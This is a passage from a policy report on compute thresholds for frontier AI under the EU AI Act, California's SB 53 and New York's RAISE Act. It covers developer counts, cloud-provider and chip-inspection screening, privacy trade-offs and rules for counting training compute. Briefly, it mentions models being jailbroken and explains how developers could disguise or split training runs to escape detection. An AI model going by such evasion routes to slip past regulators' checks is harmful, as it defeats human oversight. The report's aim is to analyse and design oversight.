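The EU also places lighter duties on providers of general-purpose models below the threshold. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the European Commission's AI Office sent formal questions about copyright and training data to more than 30 companies in August 2026. It chose companies that had neither published the required summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks, so the total number of companies with these duties must be higher.

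Epoch AI's list gives numerical estimates above 10^26 FLOP for only two models, xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26. Epoch AI labels the Claude Opus 4 estimate speculative and gives a likely range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so the model could fall on either side of the threshold. An October article by the Carnegie Endowment (2025) also reported that only a few models exceeded 10^26, but it named OpenAI and xAI as the developers and expected other major laboratories to follow soon. For 2025, xAI can therefore be counted above the threshold with fair confidence, but counting any other developer is an educated guess.

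The group is almost certainly larger by late 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Yet the largest known run in its 2026 overview is still xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26. It seems more likely that developers have stopped releasing compute figures than that nobody has done a larger run.

Computing capacity is no obstacle to reaching the threshold. Epoch AI converts OpenAI's disclosed data-centre power into the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, which could perform 10^26 operations in under two days on the assumptions in the first row of the table. Epoch AI tracks chip use at five leading frontier developers, namely OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's superintelligence laboratory and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). A reasonable guess is that a 10^26 FLOP threshold would cover those five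 and a handful of others, some of them Chinese. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025) projected around 30 models above that threshold by the start of 2027, but most developers release more than one model, so the number of developers would be smaller.

### How far the counts can be wrong

When a developer publishes nothing useful about a model's training compute, Epoch AI often estimates it from the model's scores on standard tests. It checked this method on models whose compute it knew, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For example, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, which would wrongly put the model above the EU threshold of 10^25. Two of the seven checks that Epoch AI reports have this error. It also lists another 22 models that are probably below 10^25 but might not be.

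Some of the 33 may not belong there either. Inflection said Inflection-2.5 took 40 percent of the compute of GPT-4, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 based on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI raised the figure to 10^25 because the model outperforms its predecessor, which used exactly that much. The margins of error are wider in Epoch AI's main database, where it considers "confident" records accurate within a factor of three, "likely" ones within ten and "speculative" ones within thirty. A "likely" estimate of 5 × 10^25 could therefore describe a model anywhere from 5 × 10^24 to 5 × 10^26, a range that includes both thresholds.

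These errors affect the number of models much more than the number of developers. OpenAI would remain above the 10^25 threshold even if Epoch AI had misjudged several of its eight models, whereas Aramco and Huawei are each included because of one model estimated at 1.1 × 10^25. The developers whose inclusion is doubtful are therefore mostly those just above the threshold.

Developers know their own compute totals, and official counts should start to replace outside guesses. Article 52 of the EU's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the Act's compute condition or learning that it will (European Commission, *Article 52*). The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 52*).

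New York opened a registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), and large frontier developers must register by 1 January 2027. Under the text published by the New York State Senate, the state will divide the cost of running the scheme among them in proportional shares, so officials will need an exact list of them. The list will omit companies that have passed 10^26 FLOP but have modest revenue, because only large developers have to register.

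### What the revenue test changes

The $500 million size test is based on the gross revenue of a developer's whole group in the previous calendar year. According to the Carnegie Endowment article, most of SB 53's requirements apply only to developers above both this figure and the compute threshold. An analysis for the California Assembly calls the bill "very light-touch" and much narrower than its predecessor.

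When New York amended its law, it replaced its compute-based definition of a large frontier developer with the revenue test. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes this as narrowing the group of developers with the heavier duties.

The revenue test probably removes no developer from the heavier tier at present, since OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the group that owns xAI all earn far more than $500 million a year. If the states used a lower compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the test would exempt Inflection from the heavier duties and, on 2025 revenue, probably Mistral and Zhipu as well. Aramco, with a single borderline model, would still face those duties because its oil sales put it above the revenue limit.

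New companies with investment but little revenue are the developers who could benefit soon. A start-up that rented 10,000 B200s could pass 10^26 FLOP in roughly three to six months, on the utilisation figures above, without having sold anything. It would then be covered, but only by the lighter duties. If its revenue reached $600 million in 2027, it would become a large developer only in January 2028. That delay may be reasonable for a small firm, but a fast-growing one could release several frontier models in the meantime. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy (2025)* warns that rules based on a developer's size can overlook small firms with influential models, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek.

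Other parts of the definitions also change the count. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, the New York law applies to models developed, deployed or operated in the state, wherever the company has its headquarters, and it exempts some academic research by New York colleges. The law can therefore cover a foreign developer that the Commerce Department would not have counted. The affiliate rule also stops a rich company from avoiding the heavier duties by putting its laboratory in a small subsidiary.

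### The share of people who owe nothing

The exempt share is the proportion of computer users on whom a rule places no duty. Cloud companies do not publish comparable counts of the customers who rent AI chips, so the calculation needs an assumed total. If there are a million such customers and 15 covered companies, the top of the Commerce Department's range, the exempt share is 99.9985 percent. The assumed total makes little difference. With only 100,000 customers the share is 99.985 percent, and it would fall below 99 percent only if there were fewer than 1,500 customers worldwide.

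The exempt share is smaller when counted by models instead of cloud customers, because most cloud customers never train a model. Epoch AI identified at least 324 models that had probably taken more than 10^23 FLOP to train by May 2025. If about 33 of them were above 10^25 and two above 10^26, the EU threshold exempted roughly 90 percent of these models and the American one more than 99 percent. The true shares are probably higher, because the count includes only models that Epoch AI had found.

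A handful of covered developers use a substantial part of the world's AI compute, although Epoch AI concludes that the leading laboratories do not use most of it. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic probably had over a million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, compared with OpenAI's 1.7 million. This concentration favours thresholds, because a regulator can learn about a good deal of the activity that matters by talking to a few companies.

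Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned around 71 percent of global AI compute in late 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. But OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, so cloud companies hold the usage records of some of the most closely regulated developers.

A high exempt share is good evidence that the law burdens few people, because nearly everyone who uses a computer, including nearly everyone who uses one for AI, can ignore its filings, audits and fees.

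A high exempt share is poor evidence about privacy. The NSA's phone-records programme had 40 targets in 2017, when the United States alone had about 325 million people, so by the same arithmetic its exempt share was above 99.9999 percent. The agency still received hundreds of millions of call records, and a compute threshold is unlikely to exempt nearly as large a share.

The exempt share also does not measure danger. DeepSeek's models were below 10^26 FLOP in October 2025, so a Californian regulator would have counted the company as exempt. The Carnegie Endowment article reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found DeepSeek's models far more vulnerable than comparable American models to hijacking and to jailbreaking, in which a user tricks a model into ignoring its safety rules.

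This count also treats users of a covered developer's products as exempt, although a law can still affect them through the developer. When the EU's AI Office first used its investigatory powers, on 29 August 2026, it sent one set of questions about safety and security, reportedly to developers of some of the most advanced models. According to Mondaq, one concern was ensuring that someone monitors how people use a model after release. Such monitoring could put millions of users under observation without the law covering any more companies.

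## Finding who is above the threshold, and whose computing must be examined to do so

A statute can set a threshold without providing any way to find the developers above it. The method used to find them determines how many other people's computing is examined. The same threshold, covering the same dozen or so developers, could involve screening only those developers or every customer of every cloud provider.

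The method used to find who is above the threshold also determines how much an examiner learns about each person, from roughly how much she spends to what her company plans to sell next year or which patients her hospital is treating.

Governments have tried to make developers report themselves and have proposed making cloud providers identify and report their customers. Researchers have also suggested that inspectors check the chips directly.

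### Developers report themselves

With self-reporting, only developers who think a rule applies to them send the government anything. Under the September 2024 proposal in the Federal Register, a company would have to email the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security every quarter if it had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations or planned to do so within six months. The Bureau would then send questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. None of the required topics, which came from Executive Order 14110, directly concerns the people who use the model.

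The government would have held the answers. The Defense Production Act, the 1950 statute behind the proposal, forbids officials to publish such information unless the President decides that secrecy would harm national defence. The Bureau still called the information extremely sensitive and sensibly asked for advice on how to store it, since one office would have known how every leading American laboratory protects its models. But the risk is mainly to companies' secrets, with little risk to personal privacy.

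A developer above the threshold might not report. The Act lets the government inspect books and premises and take sworn testimony, but officials need some reason to visit a particular company. The proposal gave them one by also requiring reports from anyone with a very fast computing cluster. Officials could then ask a company with a big cluster and no declared model what it was using the cluster for. This check could miss some developers, because the cluster threshold was 10^20 operations per second, and a developer could reach 10^26 FLOP in 100 days with about 29,000 H100s, whose combined peak speed is less than a third of the cluster threshold. A foreign company that rented American machines from abroad also had nothing to file.

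California gets less warning because SB 53 does not require developers to tell the state when a training run starts. Officials learn of a new model mostly from the report its developer publishes on release. A large developer that fails to publish a required document or report an incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That is less than 3 percent of the lowest rental cost estimated earlier for a 10^26 FLOP run, so fear of bad publicity is probably a stronger reason to comply.

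SB 53 also protects employees who work on safety risks if they report a violation. An earlier bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), or SB 1047, passed both houses in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Its whistleblower rules, archived in full in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), were broader. They protected contractors and unpaid advisers, and they let employees warn officials about a dangerous model below the threshold.

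Whistleblowers can help officials catch developers that exceed the threshold and fail to report it, without expanding the group being screened. A run above 10^26 FLOP takes thousands of chips and a sizeable staff, so many people know about it, and an employee who comes forward exposes only their own employer. But this works only where employees can speak safely, so it does little about developers in countries that would punish employees for speaking out.

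### The 2024 identity rule for cloud customers

Eight months before its self-reporting proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security addressed cloud providers in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), which combined a know-your-customer rule with a duty to report large training runs. The know-your-customer rule came from a January 2021 executive order about foreign hackers, who rent American servers, attack someone and move to other servers before investigators catch up. The reporting duty came from Executive Order 14110.

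The identity checks had no threshold because hackers need only a cheap server. They applied to every account, including free trials, with an American company that rents out processing, storage or networks. Each provider had to collect the customer's name, address, means and source of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers and the internet addresses used to access the account. It had to verify the identity only of foreign customers, and of foreigners who controlled a customer or owned at least a quarter of it. But it had to collect these details from Americans too, in order to tell who was foreign.

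The draft required providers to keep these records for two years after a customer closed her account or last used it. It did not require secure deletion for accounts that turned out to belong only to Americans, though the Bureau asked for comments on whether it should. The Bureau dropped the idea of collecting national identification numbers, which it considered unnecessary and too burdensome. The European rulings on phone records would probably allow most of this, though not because it is targeted.

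The size of a training run mattered only in the second half of the proposal. A provider that knew a foreign customer was using its machines to train a large model that could be used in cyberattacks would have had to report the customer's identity and the existence of the run. The Bureau left the technical conditions, including any FLOP figure, to later rules. A provider counted as knowing about a run if it was aware of a high probability that the run existed or deliberately avoided the facts. Because violations could bring civil and criminal penalties, a cautious provider would probably have examined more customers than the rule required, much as banks report doubtful transactions to protect themselves.

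Providers would have kept most of the records, and the Bureau estimated that there were between 25 and 1,837 providers. The upper figure adds every American telecommunications reseller to the 25 main providers, though the Bureau expected most resellers to be unaffected. About 1,790 of the resellers have 500 or fewer employees. Keeping the records with companies avoids one giant government database, but it could leave many small firms holding the payment and connection records of people they know nothing about, and small firms are often poor at protecting such records.

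Despite all this data collection, the rule would have missed an American company that secretly trained a frontier model on rented machines. The provider would have recorded the company's name but would not have had to report the training run.

### Objections to the identity checks

Much of the criticism was about effectiveness. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology think tank, agreed in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that foreign attackers should not exploit American machines, but argued that the proposed measures would not work. The Bureau had received similar criticism in the 21 comments on its 2021 outline. Some commenters warned that attackers are clever enough to avoid identity checks, and most expected the rules to burden providers. Others expected customers to move to foreign providers because the Commerce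 Secretary could also restrict accounts from particular countries or people. But many commenters wanted broad record-keeping, and they generally supported verifying all prospective customers.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) reports that critics, including the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, which advises the President, thought that checking the identities of all foreign cloud customers would be ineffective, intrude on privacy and harm American providers. Heim and his colleagues want cloud providers to help enforce AI rules, but they avoid defending these general checks and limit their own proposal to customers with very large workloads.

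Feldgoise and Dohmen, analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, took nearly the opposite position. They supported the identity requirement despite its limitations, but advised the Bureau not to introduce the AI-training provisions until it had persuaded allies to adopt matching rules. Their advice makes sense if a foreign developer can switch to a provider in another country.

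The evasion argument is much stronger for hackers than for AI developers. A hacker can rent a server for a few dollars with a stolen card, but somebody spending $38 million or more on chips has to negotiate a contract and needs at least a front company with a bank account. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could treat these customers as banks treat high-risk clients, making extra inquiries and sometimes commissioning intelligence reports on who really owns them. These checks would be very intrusive, but only for a handful of customers.

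So the identity checks, which would have examined the most people, were also the least useful part of the rule for enforcing a threshold. They rested mainly on the 2021 order, whereas the training reports lost their legal basis when Executive Order 14110 was revoked.

### SB 1047's duties on computing clusters

SB 1047 limited its customer checks to large users. In the bill's text, as AGORA reproduces it, anyone operating a connected cluster with a peak speed of at least 10^20 operations per second (about 44,000 B200 chips) had to check customers who used enough computing to train a "covered model". A covered model was one that took more than 10^26 operations to train and cost more than $100 million at market cloud prices.

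The operator then had to:

- record the customer's identity, payment details, contact details and business purpose;
- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model, and repeat the check each time it used that much computing again;
- keep the internet address, date and time of every access;
- hold its records for seven years and give them to the Attorney General on request;
- be able to shut down promptly any resources the customer was using to train or run models.

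An operator that broke these rules faced a penalty of up to $50,000 the first time and $100,000 after that, capped at $10 million for related violations. The bill also let operators ask a corporate customer for company contact details instead of an individual employee's, to avoid collecting unnecessary personal information.

These duties require more than the federal identity rule but affect far fewer people. At $2 to $4 per chip-hour, $100 million buys 25 to 50 million hours, or about 2,900 to 5,700 chips running for a year. Few customers buy that much, and some who do are not training anything. A company that runs a popular chatbot on somebody else's model might need thousands of chips to answer its users, and on the broadest reading of "sufficient to train" the operator would have to ask about that company's business too. An honest answer would presumably be enough, but the operator would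 still have to keep the company's access records for seven years.

The bill would also have missed developers who used smaller clusters. About 8,000 B200s can perform 10^26 operations in 100 days if they run efficiently, but their combined peak speed is less than a fifth of the speed at which an operator's duties applied. A developer who wanted to avoid questions could have used a medium-sized provider.

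### What providers can tell without reading customers' work

Heim and colleagues examined the privacy policies of large and small cloud providers and interviewed six of them between October 2023 and February 2024. They concluded that providers already hold most of what they would need to enforce a threshold.

| Record | Do providers already have it? | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Name, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Who the customer is, unless she has falsified them |
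| Type and number of chips, hours rented | Yes, for billing | The most computing she can have done |
| Power use, traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Whether many machines are working on one job |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some providers do | Whether the job looks like training |
| Code, data and training settings | No | What the model is and what she trained it on |

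The billing records are the most useful for sparing customers closer examination. From them, the provider can calculate the most computing a customer could have done if the chips had run at peak speed. No single training run can be larger than that total, so if it is below the threshold, the provider can clear the customer without knowing what the chips were used for. The records would be very hard for a customer to falsify because the provider itself allocates the chips.

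If the total is above the threshold, the provider has to find out what kind of work it was. According to Heim and colleagues, training a frontier model in 2024 used tens of thousands of chips that ran at a fairly constant rate, exchanged data in recognisable patterns, and communicated little with the outside internet. By contrast, a service that answers users' questions communicates with them constantly. Providers can write simple rules based on such features or train software to recognise them.

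The evidence that software can identify computing jobs from usage records is promising, but it comes from easier conditions than real monitoring would involve. Researchers at MIT released records of more than 3,000 jobs run on AI chips, and software trained on such records identified which of ten types of AI model a job was using with 95 percent accuracy. Most studies use jobs that the researchers ran themselves on a few hardware set-ups, with no customers trying to mislead them. Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5 percent error rate may be too high if a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. They suggest asking large customers to declare what they are doing, comparing the declaration with the usage pattern, and following up when the software is unsure.

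A customer can disguise a training job, though this usually slows it down. Heim and colleagues expect more people to try as the models become more valuable, and they compare this to criminals breaking up bank deposits to stay below a reporting limit. Some usage data can reveal details of a customer's work, so a provider that collects more of it to detect disguised jobs will intrude further on honest customers.

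To check what data a customer used, or whether she ran a particular safety test, a provider would have to see her code or data. Heim and colleagues consider this unacceptable as a routine practice. They would also have a provider report a customer to the government only when it has reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. This arrangement is fairly similar to the use of drug-sniffing dogs in the American cases.

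Provider checks are weakest where the provider and the developer are the same company or close partners, because the provider's report then adds little to the developer's own. Google trains its models on its own machines, and Anthropic's providers include its investors Amazon and Google. Heim and colleagues note that such partners have a strong incentive to agree on a false report, since both profit from faster progress, and they recommend outside scrutiny and a whistleblower scheme. This weakness is a smaller problem for privacy, because these developers are already well known and an inspector can go straight to them.

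### Checking the chips

Inspectors could also examine the machines, using a design that Shavit (2023) proposed in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* Firmware, the low-level software built into a chip, would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights in the chip's memory for an inspector to retrieve later. The developer would keep records detailed enough to prove how it produced those weights. Governments would also track sales of specialised AI chips so that nobody could secretly collect a large number of them.

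Shavit left ordinary consumer devices out of the scheme and designed it to keep developers' models, data and settings confidential. The snapshot can be a short code computed from the weights, and an inspector can learn nothing from it until the developer supplies records that reproduce it. The scheme would screen everyone who owns specialised chips, including universities with a few dozen, plus any customer whose job was on a chip that an inspector chose. Inspectors would miss smuggled chips, chips made before the new firmware, and chips whose owners had tampered with the firmware. The scheme needs cooperation from chip makers and a register of chips, ideally in many countries, so it would take longer to introduce than the other two methods.

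Later work has tried to let customers prove facts about their computing without revealing anything else. Many modern chips, including the H100, have a trusted execution environment, a sealed area that keeps its contents secret but can certify what software it is running. Heim and colleagues explained in 2024 how a customer could use one to show a provider, or a regulator directly, that she had run a required safety test or had not used a forbidden dataset. At the time, nobody had fully validated these techniques in commercial use, and an existing method for proving what data went into a model still required the developer to share sensitive data with the checker.

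Such proofs would help covered developers more than the screened group, since developers could satisfy an inspector without exposing trade secrets. A customer with two chips should not have to prove anything, and requiring every customer to run a proof that she is small would place a new duty on the people the threshold exempts.

### The charge of pervasive monitoring

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, argued in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues around AI and Robotics* (2023) that limits on general-purpose computing need pervasive monitoring. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI education and research group fast.ai, argued the same that year in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*.

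Applied to a compute threshold, the reasoning is roughly that the same chips can train a language model, design a drug or render a film, and nothing about the chips shows which they are doing. To stop people from doing one of these things without permission, somebody would have to check what everyone is doing with their chips. People who wanted to avoid the check would move to wherever nobody was looking, so the authorities would have to keep extending it.

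The usual reply is that large runs are few and easy to notice. A good gaming graphics card performs around 10^14 operations per second, so it would need more than 30,000 years to reach 10^26 operations. Nobody therefore has to monitor home computers. A run on 29,000 H100s draws about 20 megawatts for the chips alone, as much electricity as 17,000 average American homes. It also costs tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, and Heim and colleagues rely on this cost when they argue that rules for frontier-scale customers affect only a small number of companies.

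But whoever supplies the chips is best placed to notice a training run. Some data centres draw hundreds of megawatts, and an outside observer can't tell whether 20 of those megawatts are serving one customer or a thousand. The government therefore depends on the provider, and the reply works only if the provider can identify the large customers without learning much about the others.

Thierer and Howard also have a point about pressure to extend the checks, because some of it comes from supporters of compute governance. Heim and colleagues note that records of computing below the threshold could help identify developers who split their runs, or worrying trends in particular regions. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that capability increasingly comes from what people do with a model after training, and suggest, among other measures, governing how customers run frontier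 models and systems in the cloud. Far more customers run models than train them at this scale, so a check on how customers run models could screen a much larger group.

### A provider with 100,000 customers

Suppose a cloud provider has 100,000 customers and 500,000 B200 chips. In the past year, five customers have each trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, but only four of them have told the government. The figures are invented, apart from the speed of the chip, but a large cloud company might plausibly resemble this.

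Under self-reporting, the government learns the names of four of the five developers above the threshold and nothing about the other 99,996 customers. It will find the fifth only if an employee talks or the company publicizes its model. Under the 2024 identity rule, the provider has files on all 100,000 customers but no list of the five. If the fifth developer is American, nobody has to report it.

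Now suppose the provider checks its bills first. At peak speed, a B200 takes about 12.3 million hours to perform 10^26 operations. The provider's chips can supply at most 4.4 billion hours in a year, so no more than about 350 customers could have bought that many. Suppose 50 did. The provider rules out the other 99,950 from their bills alone and examines the power and network records of the 50. If its software is wrong 5 percent of the time, the software will wrongly flag about two of the 45 large customers who are not training frontier models, and will have a 95 percent chance of flagging the silent developer.

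The order of these steps matters. If the provider ran the same software on all 100,000 customers, it would wrongly flag about 5,000 of them, a thousand for every real frontier developer. It would also examine everyone's working patterns, including those of the student with two chips.

The provider could skip even the billing calculation for most customers. It could check only those who hold at least 1,000 connected B200s at once, and it already knows who they are because it has to connect the chips. At most 500 customers can hold that many at any one time. A developer with fewer chips would need more than 17 months at peak speed to reach 10^26 FLOP, and few developers would wait that long for one model. This is the closest provider reporting comes to the ordinary speed camera in the German comparison, though a developer could still escape it by splitting a run between accounts.

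A chip inspection would work by sampling. If the silent developer's run occupies 8,000 chips, or 1.6 percent of the total, an inspector who picks 190 chips at random during the run has a better than 95 percent chance of picking at least one of the developer's. The chance of picking one of the student's two chips is about one in 1,300.

| Method | Customers examined | What the examiner sees | Who holds the records | Silent developer |
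|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reporting | 4 | The developers' own answers about their models and security | Government | Missed unless someone talks |
| 2024 identity rule | 100,000 | Names, payment and contact details, internet addresses | Provider | Missed if American |
| Bills, then usage patterns | 100,000 by bill, 50 by usage pattern | Total hours, then power use and network traffic | Provider, which reports about seven customers | Probably found |
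| Only customers with 1,000 or more connected chips | At most 500 at a time | Size of the order, then power use and network traffic | Provider | Probably found |
| Random chip inspection | About 190 | A code computed from the model weights, if there is one | Inspectors | Probably found |

On these numbers, Thierer and Howard's charge is a fair criticism of the identity rule the Commerce Department proposed, which would have examined everyone and might still have missed the developer in question. It is a much weaker criticism of a check that starts from the size of an order, because the provider has to know that size to supply the chips. Such a check is only a possible design, and no legislature has enacted it.

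How many customers the provider can rule out from their bills also depends on the height of the threshold. At 10^25 FLOP, about 3,500 customers could have bought enough chip time in a year. At 10^23, the old federal figure for biological models, 12,300 chip-hours would be enough, and the provider has enough chips for all 100,000 of its customers to buy that many. The student would reach that number by running her two B200s continuously for eight and a half months. The provider could then no longer rule her out from her bill and would have to look at what she was doing.

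## Adding up compute across runs, models and cloud providers

A cloud provider can work out from a customer's bills how much compute the customer bought, but a legal threshold applies to the compute used to build one model. Developers build a model in many separate jobs over several months. Some jobs fail, some start from an existing model, and some produce text that a later job trains on. A threshold therefore needs a rule for which jobs count toward the total.

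The counting rule mattered little when the EU drafted its threshold, because pre-training then made up 90 to 99 percent of a model's training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Counting everything else raised the total by at most a ninth. Developers now do much more besides pre-training, including reinforcement learning to improve reasoning, training on synthetic data (text or other material generated by an AI model), and distillation, which trains a model to imitate a stronger one. They also build reward models, which score a model's outputs during reinforcement learning. Epoch AI warns that regulators often leave these methods out of the count, though they can take a lot of compute and improve models considerably.

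### What counts in California and New York

California's SB 53 and the revised RAISE Act, as published in the New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026), have almost identical counting rules. Both add the compute used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications the developer applies" to that of the original training run, and both count integer and floating-point operations equally.

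Neither California's definition nor New York's addresses synthetic data, distillation or failed runs. "Original training run" most naturally means the run that produced the model, which would exclude abandoned attempts. Generating training text is harder to classify, since it happens before the run but may contribute a good deal to the result. Developers have to settle such points themselves. Legal 500's compliance guide *New York RAISE Act* (2026) sensibly advises them to record their computing assumptions in a memo, which would at least show a regulator that they made the calculation in good faith.

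The first version of New York's law, in the 2025 text from the New York State Senate, defined a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of compute, or one distilled from such a model at a compute cost above $5 million. At the rents and chip speeds used earlier in this report, $5 million buys between 3 × 10^24 and 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so the distillation clause, which the legislature later repealed, covered some models at a small fraction of the main threshold.

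The repeal has a drawback, because a distilled model can gain much of its teacher's ability without the compute used to train the teacher. But the clause would have been hard to enforce against a developer that did not report itself. Officials would have needed to know whose outputs the developer had trained on, and the obvious place to look is AI companies' records of their customers' use.

### The European Commission's longer list

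The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) are much more detailed. As a general rule, a developer should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. For synthetic data that is not publicly available, this includes the compute used to generate samples the developer later discards. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts, because it needed all of them to find those ten. When a developer merges the weights of several models or starts from existing weights, the compute used to produce those weights also counts.

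The exclusions are almost as important:

- synthetic data that is publicly accessible;
- tests of the model, including red-teaming;
- research that helps only because people learn from it, and failed experiments in generating data;
- training the teacher model used in distillation;
- training reward models and other auxiliary models;
- recomputation, in which chips repeat a calculation because storing the first result would take too much memory.

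Some of these exclusions are practical. Nobody can reliably tell which public web pages an AI model wrote, so a developer that trains on the web could not count the compute used to generate them. Excluding recomputation also makes sense, because recomputation saves memory without improving the model. The case for leaving out teacher models and reward models is weaker, because Epoch AI lists both among the sources of better performance.

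The guidelines set out how the Commission intends to enforce the AI Act, but they do not bind developers, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

The Frontier Model Forum represents large AI developers, which benefit from a narrow count, but its *Measuring Training Compute* mostly agrees with the Commission. Under its advice, recomputation and discarded branches do not count, and every operation counts equally whatever its numerical precision. If a developer combines separately trained models and trains the result further, all their compute counts. A chatbot and a separately trained safety filter remain two models, even if users only ever encounter them together.

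The two differ more on reporting. The Commission accepts an estimate that the developer believes is accurate to within 30 percent. The Forum would let developers ignore small operations that together change the total by less than 5 percent. It also proposes that a developer with several versions of one model above a threshold report only the best one in each period, such as every six months. This would reduce paperwork, but a less capable version with fewer safeguards could be more dangerous.

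### Counting a model's whole ancestry

Some advocates of strict limits on AI development have proposed the widest rule, which would count all the computation in a model's causal history. The total would include the base model, any model that wrote part of the training data, the models that produced that model's data, and so on back to September 2021. Only a model built entirely from random numbers and material that provably existed before that date would need no further accounting.

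This rule would also weight operations by precision. An 8-bit operation would count as one standard FLOP, a 16-bit operation as 1.2 and a 32-bit operation as 1.3, since more precise arithmetic may contribute somewhat more to the finished model. The Commission and the Forum both rejected such weights, which would require agreement on how much each level of precision should count.

A causal-history rule has an advantage over the others. If a small model gets most of its capabilities from a large one, the size of its own training run is a poor guide to what it can do, and the rule would take the large model into account. But almost everyone who adapts a frontier model would end up above the threshold. A student who uses 10^19 FLOP to fine-tune a published model that took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train would have the whole 2 × 10^26 counted toward their total. The threshold would then cover hobbyists,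 although it was meant to confine duties to a few companies.

| Compute spent on | SB 53 and RAISE Act | European Commission | Frontier Model Forum | Causal-history rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | Counts | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the same developer | Counts | Counts | Implied | Counts |
| Generating private synthetic data | Not stated | Counts, with discarded samples | Not stated | Counts, with the training of the model that wrote it |
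| Generating public synthetic data | Not stated | Excluded | Not stated | Counts |
| Failed experiments or discarded branches | Not stated | Excluded | Excluded | Counts only if the model used their output |
| Training a teacher model | Not stated | Excluded | Not stated | Counts |
| Reused or merged weights | Unclear if someone else trained them | Counts | Counts if trained further together | Counts |

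### One model under each rule

Suppose a developer pre-trains a base model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, then uses 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning and 2 × 10^25 on fine-tuning. All the arithmetic is 16-bit.

| Rule | Total | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only, as Heim and Koessler prefer | 6 × 10^25 | No |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | 1.1 × 10^26 | Yes |
| European Commission's method | 1.1 × 10^26, plus any private synthetic data | Yes |
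| Frontier Model Forum's method | 1.1 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Causal-history rule | At least 1.3 × 10^26 | Yes |

In the EU, the developer would have duties under any of these rules, because training the base model alone took six times the 10^25 threshold. With a 10^26 threshold, the answer depends on whether the later stages count, and less obvious details can also change it.

One ambiguity is which compute counts as reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model generates many attempts at a problem, and the developer uses their scores to adjust its parameters. Suppose generating attempts used 2.5 × 10^25 of the 3 × 10^25 operations. Counting only the compute that directly adjusts parameters would reduce the total to 8.5 × 10^25, which is below the threshold. The Commission uses this narrower measure for ordinary general-purpose models, but it uses cumulative compute, including the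 attempts, to decide whether a model poses systemic risk. Neither state law specifies which measure to use, though excluding the attempts would be an odd reading of "reinforcement learning", because the model learns from them.

The total also depends on whether the stages follow one another. If the developer fine-tunes the base model into a coding product and separately applies reinforcement learning to make a reasoning product, it has one model at 8 × 10^25 and another at 9 × 10^25, and neither passes 10^26 on its own. The Commission might still add all the compute together, because it treats all later work by the same developer as part of one model's lifecycle. Under the state laws, counting the two separately seems more natural, since neither product was built on the other.

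Compute used to generate synthetic data could move a model the other way. Without the fine-tuning, the example totals 9 × 10^25. If the developer had also used 1.5 × 10^25 to generate private training text, the Commission's method would give 1.05 × 10^26. A developer in California could reasonably argue for either number.

Even the error the Commission permits is large compared with these margins. If an estimate of 1.1 × 10^26 is accurate to within 30 percent, the true figure could be anywhere from 7.7 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^26. None of this makes much difference for a model at 5 × 10^26, but a developer just above or below 10^26 cannot always be sure whether it is covered. A threshold is therefore a little less objective than its single number makes it appear. Since the basic state duties are light, such a developer would probably do best to comply anyway.

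### When another company does the later work

Many developers publish their models' weights, and other companies adapt them. Suppose company A trains the base model in the example and company B, working independently, does the reinforcement learning and fine-tuning.

The finished model took 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, so it seems to be a frontier model under both state laws. But both define a frontier developer by the computing that "the person has used, or intends to use". A used 6 × 10^25 FLOP and B used 5 × 10^25, so on the most natural reading neither is a frontier developer, and nobody has to publish a report about the model. A regulator could argue that the statutory total includes the original run and that B should take responsibility for the whole, but the wording makes this difficult.

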